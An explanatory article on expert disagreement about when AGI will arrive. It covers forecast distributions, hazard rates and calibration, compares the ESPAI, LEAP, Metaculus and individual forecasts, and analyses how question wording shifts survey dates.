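# Expert disagreement about when AGI will arrive: are short timelines overconfident or underweighted?

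## What is a forecast distribution over AGI dates, and what would make it overconfident?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish estimates, called timelines, of when it will arrive. The exact definition varies between estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasts set the bar higher or lower, which can move the estimated date by decades.

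Most AGI timelines reach the public as a single number, such as "AGI by 2030" or "I have a two-year timeline". *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, lists what a speaker might mean by "two years": the time until AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, the time until it reaches some other probability, or the average time across the cases in which AGI arrives at all. The speaker may also have nothing so definite in mind. For the same person, these definitions can give dates that are decades apart.

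### Reading a timeline as a curve

A forecaster who gives a single number has, at least implicitly, a forecast distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among all possible arrival dates and may reserve some for "never". Adding up the probabilities from the earliest year onwards gives the cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. If someone puts 5% on 2027, 5% on 2028 and 4% on 2029, the curve reads 5%, 10% and 14% in those years. It can only rise or stay level, and if the forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, it levels off at 80%.

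Few people can state a full probability distribution, so surveys ask for a few points on it. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers for three points each on the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. Others gave its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45.

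A percentile is the year in which the cumulative curve reaches a given probability. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their 25th percentile was therefore 2029, and their 50th percentile, the median, was 2033. The early tail is the probability that AGI arrives within about five years of the forecast. For the Metaculus forecasters it was between 25% and 50%, which the median alone does not show.

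The mode of a forecast distribution is the single most likely year, which can differ from the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The year in the title was close to the authors' mode, but the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer medians, which makes his forecast seem to have shifted by about a year more than it did. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* addresses this mistake. The group also stresses that it never claimed to be confident of 2027.

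The mean is often no use here, because if a forecaster gives even a tiny probability to AGI never arriving, the mean arrival date is infinite or undefined.

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Someone who rolls a die until a six comes up faces a hazard rate of one in six on every throw. The chance that the first six comes on the third throw is lower, about 12%, because the first two throws must not be sixes.

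### Why the curves lean right

Forecasts of AGI, plotted year by year, usually rise to an early peak and then decline over many decades. This is partly because AGI cannot arrive before the date of the forecast, but there is no latest date by which it must arrive.

A forecaster who has no view about trends might think that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. That forecaster will put 10% on the first year, 9% on the second and 8.1% on the third. Later years get less because AGI can only first arrive in them if the earlier years have passed without it.

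Errors in estimating difficulty also tend to be proportional. If a researcher thinks AGI is ten years away but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the range runs from just over three years to thirty, which leaves about seven years on the early side and twenty on the late side. Many forecasters also consider two possibilities. Either present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and money, in which case it may be close, or they lack something nobody has yet found, in which case the wait could be very long. Spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy forever, so a forecaster who thinks progress depends on that growth in spending will assign a high hazard rate to the next few years and a lower one after that.

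This pattern doesn't always hold. A person convinced that AGI needs at least two more decades of basic science will put the peak of their distribution well into the 2040s. Some of the skew in published survey curves also comes from the analysis. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which always has its longer tail on the right, to every respondent's answers.

### Two forecasters with the same median

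Forecaster A thinks the next few years are special, so she gives AGI a hazard rate of 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030 and, if the current push fails, 2% a year after that. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 is 0.9^4, or 0.656, so the chance that it has is 34%. With the 2% hazard rate from 2031, the chance that it still has not arrived falls to 50.5% by the end of 2043 and 49.4% by the end of 2044, so her median is in 2044.

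Forecaster B sees nothing special about the next few years, so he uses the same hazard rate throughout. For his median to also fall in 2044, that rate has to be about 3.9%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 10% a year to 2030, then 2% | 3.9% every year |
| Mode | 2027 | 2027 |
| Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | 34% | 15% |
| Chance by end of 2035 | 41% | 30% |
| Median | 2044 | 2044 |
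| Chance by end of 2060 | 64% | 74% |
| 90th percentile | 2124 | 2084 |

A and B could both truthfully give 2044, their median date for AGI, as their timeline. Both also consider 2027 the single most likely year. Yet A thinks AGI has about a one in three chance of arriving within four years, while B puts the chance below one in six. Neither the median nor the mode determines how much probability a forecast gives to early dates, which a government deciding what to have ready by 2030 would want to know.

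A also has the longer late tail, with a 90th percentile forty years after B's. Her distribution is much wider than his, so she is less confident about the date, even though she talks about 2030 and he does not. A forecaster can put a lot of probability on early dates and still be very unsure when AGI will arrive.

The example also shows that a forecaster's median can move later without any change in her hazard rates. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and neither forecaster learns anything else. B's median moves from 2044 to 2048, while A's moves to 2065 because the four years she thought most promising have passed. When people are accused of pushing their dates back, their original forecasts may have been wrong, but the later dates alone don't establish that.

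### Too narrow and too early are different faults

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three things psychologists have called "overconfidence": overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against other people, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. Only the last applies to a forecast distribution. A forecaster is overconfident when the distribution is narrower than the evidence, or the forecaster's own record, can justify. Bias is a systematic tendency to put the distribution too early or too late, whatever its width.

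Suppose, as a benchmark, that weighing all of today's evidence perfectly would produce B's curve, with a 10th percentile of 2029, a median of 2044 and a 90th percentile of 2084. A forecaster who also gives a median of 2044 but puts an 80% chance on the years 2041 to 2048 has the right median and is far too confident. Another forecaster, with a median of 2034 and an 80% range of 2027 to 2082, has a range as wide as the evidence warrants, but the median is ten years too early. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will arrive before 2031 is both overconfident and too early.

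People who expect AGI late can be overconfident too. A sceptic who gives it a 1% chance of arriving before 2060 is 99% confident that it won't, and needs strong evidence to justify that.

If a forecaster has answered many questions that have since resolved, we can distinguish overconfidence from bias by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the true answer fell. A good forecaster's answers are spread evenly, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth of the percentiles, a tenth in the next, and so on. If the forecasts were too narrow, too many answers fall at both ends, and if they were too wide, too many fall in the middle. If the forecasts were biased toward early dates, too many answers fall in the late percentiles. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes these patterns as a standard check on epidemic forecasts.

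Real forecasts can have the wrong width with or without bias. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) examines two models whose forecasts had no visible bias but were too wide. For one model, hardly any outcomes fell in the lowest or highest tenth of its forecast distributions, though a fifth should have. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports a psychology experiment in which people estimated quantities with ranges that were both too narrow and biased. The ranges should have held the true value 90% of the time but did so about 30% to 35% of the time, and most of those that missed were too high.

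A wider distribution is not always better. Bosse and colleagues repeat the usual rule of forecasting, which is to make the distribution as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated. A forecaster who spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next five hundred years avoids overconfidence but gives almost no information about when it will arrive.

### Why nobody can score an AGI forecast directly

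Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a psychology paper on probability judgment, describes it this way: of all the answers to which a person assigns a 0.6 chance of being correct, 60% should be correct. Checking this requires a set of answers, but AGI under any given definition arrives at most once, so its arrival alone gives no frequency to compare with a forecast.

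If AGI arrives in 2029, that won't prove Forecaster A's 34% right or B's 15% wrong, but it should raise our odds on A's view over B's by a factor of about 2.3, because A gave arrival by the end of 2030 about 2.3 times the probability that B did. If 2030 passes without AGI, the odds should shift towards B by a factor of only 1.3. Shifts of that size are weak evidence, so we may never know whether 15% or 34% was the better forecast. More extreme forecasts are easier to test. If someone gave 95% to arrival by the end of 2030 and it didn't happen, the odds would shift towards B by a factor of 17, so part of the case against very confident short timelines will get a serious test within a few years.

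Until then, the evidence has to come from related questions that have already resolved. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* checked four forecasts per person, each with a range that should have contained the true value 75% of the time. A calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The median expert's ranges contained two, and the median non-expert's contained none. On AI itself, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as well as the other respondents.

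It is debatable how far this applies to AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions about AI, such as a test score next year, but badly calibrated on a vague, long-range one. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw their questions at random from ordinary life, because hand-picked quiz questions include too many tricky ones. Nobody knows what a random sample of questions like "when will AGI arrive?" would look like.

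A group's forecasts can sometimes be shown to be overconfident before the outcomes are known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest. About 90% of the ranges should contain the true value, but Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reported that they were so narrow and scattered that at most half could, whatever the value turned out to be. He found the same overconfidence across all the questions, and thought it affected readers who expect AGI soon as well as those who dismiss the technology. The argument is sound, but it doesn't identify which members of the group are overconfident. His readers are also not the people whose AGI dates reach governments.

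### The two charges

People make two complaints about AGI forecasts that seem at first to contradict each other. The first is that short timelines are overconfident. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, place AGI within one to four years, and critics answer that nobody has the evidence to be so sure. The second is that surveys and official reports underweight early arrival, either by giving it too little probability or by mentioning it with so little emphasis that readers plan as if it could not happen.

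Some people can be overconfident in short timelines while others give them too little weight. If the right probability of AGI by the end of 2030 lies between B's 15% and A's 34%, an executive who puts it at 95% is far too confident, and a survey respondent who puts it at 2% is giving it far too little weight. A civil servant who reports A's forecast only as "expected around 2044" has made no forecasting error, but has left out the one-in-three chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

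## How widely are the forecasts spread, within each forecaster and between groups?

Forecasters A and B had the same median, 2044, but disagreed about most of the rest of the curve. Real forecasters also disagree about the median. In forecasts from the last two years, the year by which AGI or something close to it has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from 2030 to 2098. Some of that range is due to people forecasting different events. Most individual forecasters are also unsure by decades.

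### The current forecasts

The largest survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has gone out since 2016 to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that they gave a 50% chance by 2042 to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the all-tasks milestone also used in the 2016 round. They gave a 50% chance by 2098 to full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's organisers say it is unclear why the two dates are 56 years apart, though the wording may explain some of the gap.

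The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's newest AGI dates, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. A system counts as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

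The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply even odds of AGI by the late 2050s, after accounting for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century that AGI has arrived. Their median date of 2050 applies only if the panel does agree. Adjusting for the chance that it doesn't gives about a 20% probability of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

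Two other groups give earlier dates. Metaculus forecasters give a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, on a question that sets four conditions, one of which requires robotic skills. Sentinel, a small forecasting group that tracks global risks, published five forecasters' median dates for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Assuming no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe, their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

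Some individuals also publish enough of their distributions to compare, including Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his figures in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecaster | Date asked | Event | Percentiles | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | Dec 2024 | HLMI | 50th: 2042 | not stated |
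| ESPAI researchers | Dec 2024 | FAOL | 50th: 2098 | not stated |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 25th: 2039; 50th: 2050; 75th: 2065, if before 2100 (80% likely) | below 20%, by implication |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 50th: 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) | not stated |
| Metaculus forecasters | Feb 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 25th: 2029; 50th: 2033 | between 25% and 50% |
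| Sentinel's five forecasters | 2026 | ASI, if nothing slows progress | 50th: from 2030 to 2050 | about 50% for two of the five |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10th: 2027; 50th: 2030; 90th: after 2050 | about 50% |
| Eli Lifland | 2026 | ASI | 10th: 2028; 90th: 2165 | above 10% |
| Scott Alexander | about 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25th: 2027; 50th: 2034; 75th: 2045 | between 25% and 50% |
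| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the pace of science and technology | 10th: about 2029; 50th: 2038; 90th: about 2126 | about 20% within five years |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 50th: 2045 | not stated |

The strictness of a definition is a poor guide to the date forecasters give for it. HLMI should arrive later than LEAP's AGI, because HLMI covers every task, while LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work and allows a higher cost. Yet the ESPAI researchers put HLMI eight years earlier than LEAP's conditional median, even though the LEAP experts answered sixteen months later and had seen more progress. Part of the gap may arise because LEAP's event requires a majority of the panel to recognise AGI, which could happen some years after it exists.

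LEAP's own figures are also hard to reconcile. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert in the first wave, in 2025, gave a 23% chance by 2030 to a "rapid" scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. If that is right, the figure is higher than the chance the later wave implies for agreement on AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so high answers from a minority could explain some of the difference. A commenter on the announcement also argued that it had misreported the answers to the scenario question. The 23% is therefore a weak basis for claims about what experts expect by 2030.

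### How unsure each forecaster is

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) runs from 2027 to after 2050. He puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on all later dates. If he told a minister "four years", she would probably take it to mean about three to five, and he does not think AGI is likely to arrive in that range.

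Ord's interval is wider still, from three years to a hundred. Its upper end is close to Forecaster A's 90th percentile of 2124. His median is six years earlier than hers, but he gives less probability to the next few years than she does.

Alexander explains why he gives weight to both early and late dates. AGI could come early if AI speeds up its own development, but he says nobody knows how large that effect would be, since research might run short of computing power long before it runs short of talent. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could also delay AGI by slowing progress more than he expects, and current systems might be unsuited to many jobs in a way that their other weaknesses now hide. He gives dates after 2045 a 25% chance, mostly in case he is fundamentally wrong.

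Forecasts of when superintelligence (ASI) will arrive are even wider, because they combine uncertainty about when AGI will arrive with uncertainty about how long the step from AGI to ASI will take. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for ASI runs from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's runs from 2028 to 2165. Alexander estimates the second step separately. He gives a 25% chance that less than two years will pass between AGI and an AI that could compress a century of technological progress into one year, and a 25% chance that the gap will exceed fifty years.

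Some of the width in these forecasts comes from forecasters adjusting a model's results by judgment. In mid-2026 Brendan Halstead, who works with Kokotajlo and Lifland, used their group's mathematical model to forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because the model's input data were rough and there could be limits that it doesn't represent. He chose the size of these reductions by judgment, without a formula.

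The group also chose to assume in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its intervals leave out the possibility that governments hold AI back. A forecast that allowed for this would be later, and probably wider.

Survey respondents are about as uncertain as people who write about timelines. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of ESPAI's 2023 round, reports that the half of respondents who named dates gave median waits of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. This gives an 80% interval from about 2028 to 2073. The three medians may come from different respondents, but they give a fair idea of a typical answer.

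Company leaders rarely give this much detail. 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2025 they were predicting AGI in two to five years, without clearly defining it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the more precise statements in January 2025, when he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI systems comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, his distribution is far narrower than any in the table.

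Most AI leaders have said too little for anyone to judge how widely their forecasts are spread. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks published forecasts, notes that the most famous people in AI mostly don't make specific predictions and seldom update the ones they make.

### How far apart the forecasters are

The individual answers of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round of ESPAI show how much researchers in one field disagree. Adamczewski combined the answers on HLMI and FAOL into one measure of full automation. The middle half of experts gave it between a 1% and a 60% chance of happening by 2048, and between a 25% and a 100% chance by 2103. These percentages come from curves he fitted to the answers, because respondents weren't asked about either year.

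The original answers show the same thing without curve-fitting. Among the half who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance of HLMI within ten years, by about 2033, was 10%. But at least 15% of them answered zero, and at least another 15% answered 50% or more.

The researchers disagreed with one another about as much as each of them was unsure, so one person's interval leaves out about half of the total variation. Among the respondents who named dates for HLMI, the middle 70% put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away, a factor of about seven. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% of respondents would differ by a factor of about eleven. The typical respondent's own 80% interval, from 5 to 50 years, covers a factor of ten.

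Kokotajlo's median is now 2030. In 2023, when that was seven years away, it was already an early date among AI researchers. But by the same figures, about 15% of them named 2030 or earlier for HLMI, which is at least as demanding as what he is forecasting.

Experts disagree even when the question is precise. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 LEAP question on whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it 30%. Even within one small organisation, Sentinel, the five forecasters' medians are up to twenty years apart.

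Median forecasts differ less between groups than individual forecasts do within one group. The medians for Metaculus, HLMI in ESPAI, and LEAP's superforecasters and experts span 17 years, from 2033 to 2050, partly because the definitions differ. The middle 70% of respondents in ESPAI's 2023 sample spanned 43 years, so knowing that someone is a published AI researcher is little help in predicting the date she will give.

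The range is still wide in the most recent poll, although its questions make it hard to compare with the others. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 4% thought it impossible. Although about two-thirds chose a date within five years or said AGI was already here, each person picked only one answer, so this doesn't mean that the group gave AGI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2031.

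### Two camps or a continuum?

The best evidence that forecasters split into two camps, one expecting short timelines and the other long ones, is in the answers about full automation of labour (FAOL). Adamczewski plotted how likely each respondent thought FAOL was by 2080 or 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. He called opinion "extremely polarised". For HLMI, he found no strong division of this kind in any year.

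Answers can cluster near 0% and 100% even when forecasters don't fall into two camps. Suppose a group's median dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2040 to 2160, and each forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within ten years of their median. If we ask for the probability of AGI by 2100, everyone with a median before 2090 will say 100%, everyone with a median after 2110 will say 0%, and only one in six will say anything in between. If each forecaster instead allowed for an error of fifty years in either direction, far more answers would fall in the middle.

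The survey answers fit this explanation fairly well. For FAOL, the median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, a factor of only 2.5. But the middle 70% of respondents put the 50% date anywhere from 20 to 200 years away, a factor of ten. Because individual ranges were narrow compared with the disagreement between people, respondents' probabilities for any year in the middle were bound to cluster near 0% and 100%. For HLMI, individual ranges were about as wide as the disagreement, and the clusters largely disappeared.

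There may still be a distinct group of sceptics about FAOL. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, at least 15% gave it no chance of happening within 50 years. Among those who named dates, a few chose ones so remote that the mean answer for a 10% chance was about 500,000 years, compared with a median of 40. These sceptics seem different from ordinary forecasters who expect slightly later dates. But they are at one end of a wide spread of answers, which doesn't show a matching group at the other end, separated by a gap.

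The 2022 round shows the same pattern for HLMI. *2022 AI expert survey results* plots the curves inferred for individual respondents, and nearly every combination of date and probability is close to some respondent's curve. Published individual forecasts also overlap. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and each forecaster put much of their probability on years that the other two took seriously.

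The groups are more divided on what happens after AI can do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, which the interviewers call an "epistemic divide". Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this divide. It also concerns how fast AI might improve once it improves itself, and people who agree on the date of AGI can still disagree about that.

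### How the dates have moved

The ESPAI date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 survey, which gave 2061, and the 2022 survey, which gave 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). ChatGPT came out a few months later, and the date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. Over eight years, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18.

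The FAOL date fell further. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, gives it as 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in 2023. The latest figure is 2098, so the gap between HLMI and FAOL has shrunk from 105 years to 56 in two rounds. Researchers may slowly be making their answers to the two questions more consistent, but the gap is still large.

Metaculus timelines shortened faster, then lengthened somewhat. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was 2031. 80,000 Hours notes that over the next year, both the median and the date for a 25% chance shifted later by two years. The wait until each date therefore grew by about a year.

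Superforecasters' AGI forecasts have moved much closer to the experts'. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. The 2026 LEAP superforecasters gave about a 40% chance by 2047, after accounting for their 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ. The same LEAP wave also asked a narrower question about when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.

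LEAP also followed the same people over time, which most surveys do not. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Some participants changed their forecasts by much more than these averages moved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

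Individual forecasters have changed direction too. FutureSearch charted fifteen forecasts, most of them from well-known individuals, of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the forecasts moved earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, moved his later. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, and Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in mid-2026. FutureSearch acknowledges that the definitions behind the chart are only approximately the same, but this matters less for seeing which way one person moved than for comparing two people.

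Since their 2023 forecasts, Kokotajlo's distribution has shifted later and Erdil's earlier, which has brought them closer together. Most of the other forecasters have moved in the same direction as each other at the same time. They read the same test results and often one another's arguments, so ten of them bringing their dates forward in the same spring is much weaker evidence than ten independent changes of mind.

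## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, changing the question's format moved the predicted date for HLMI by 17 years, the same as the gap between the medians of Metaculus forecasters and LEAP's experts. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the date by 69 years. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI therefore comes from the questions, and survey organisers can measure how much by giving different wordings to similar people.

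### Naming a year or giving a probability

As in 2016, ESPAI's organisers asked half the respondents for years and half for probabilities. They assigned respondents at random, and each respondent kept the same format for the whole survey. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting.

| Milestone | What respondents gave | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years |
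| HLMI (all tasks) | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL (all occupations) | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| FAOL (all occupations) | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

Researchers asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fitted curves to the answers and put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which separately would have been about 2040 and 2057.

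The format also affects the early part of the forecast. Interpolating between the 5-year and 20-year answers of the researchers who named years gives roughly a 25% chance of HLMI within ten years, while the researchers who gave probabilities said 10%.

For some occupations, the answers to the two formats hardly seem consistent. When the organisers asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But among researchers who named the year in which that chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

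The effect has gone the same way in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, but nobody has established the cause. The numbers on the form may work as hints, so that a researcher who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" starts with a low probability and raises it for each later date. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% also assumes that it will get that high. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives can't truthfully name a year. Some may have given a very large number (the mean answer for 90% was about 457,000 years), while others may have given an ordinary date that didn't reflect their doubt.

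Since HLMI hasn't arrived, we can't say which format gives better forecasts, so it seems safest to treat the two answers as a range. But the format doesn't explain the big shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years the 2022 survey found with both formats combined.

### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come slightly earlier, because it requires only that the machines could be built.

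Yet in every round, researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) at least 56 years after high-level machine intelligence. Taken literally, the 2023 dates (2116 and 2047) imply a period of about 70 years in which machines can do every task better than people, but nobody can build a machine to do certain jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected AI to do AI research better and more cheaply than humans for two generations while the world stayed normal.

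Perhaps respondents would agree that the two events are the same, and the gap comes only from how the questions are presented. If so, anyone who saw both questions together should notice the conflict and move their dates closer together. It would also mean that many researchers have no settled date in mind and form one from whatever the question makes them think of.

The questions that came before FAOL could also matter. Respondents first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. This meant they had already considered a hard case when they reached FAOL, which was not true of the HLMI question. If this explains the gap, asking people to name the hardest task before they forecast HLMI should make their HLMI forecasts much later, and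 removing the list of jobs should make their FAOL forecasts earlier.

Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This probably explains very little of the gap. The median chance given to arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the instruction were the only difference, respondents would have to think that a disruption severe enough to stop automation was more than 90% likely in that time.

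Respondents may also understand jobs and tasks differently. "Every task" might make them think of the kind of task AI researchers test, with a clear start and a score at the end, while "surgeon" makes them think of years of responsibility for patients. If so, the gap should remain even when people see both definitions together, but shrink if the HLMI question lists long, messy tasks as examples.

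Some respondents may have thought about when employers would actually replace people, although both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their review, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and a researcher hurrying through a survey could make it too. But adoption would have to be very slow to account for 56 years. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Replacing every worker would take longer than replacing half, but his estimate suggests that adoption explains only part of the difference.

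Another result from the 2023 survey supports the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating that rate of progress gave a median wait of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This support is weak because the calculation ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, whereas HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest area.

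Someone could therefore correctly cite the 2024 round of the survey to say that AI researchers expect full automation by 2042, or to say that they expect it by 2098. Adamczewski found that reports of the 2023 results had used the HLMI date far more often. He thinks the two questions should count as attempts to measure the same thing, and his combined estimate for 2023 has a median of 2073. That is a reasonable compromise if the gap comes from how the questions were presented. But if researchers really think that occupations are much harder to automate than tasks, 2073 isn't their forecast for either event.

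### Where forecasters set the bar

Most AGI questions differ from one another more obviously than HLMI and FAOL do. The definitions in these questions vary in how well the system must perform, how many jobs it must cover, how much it may cost and whether it needs a body.

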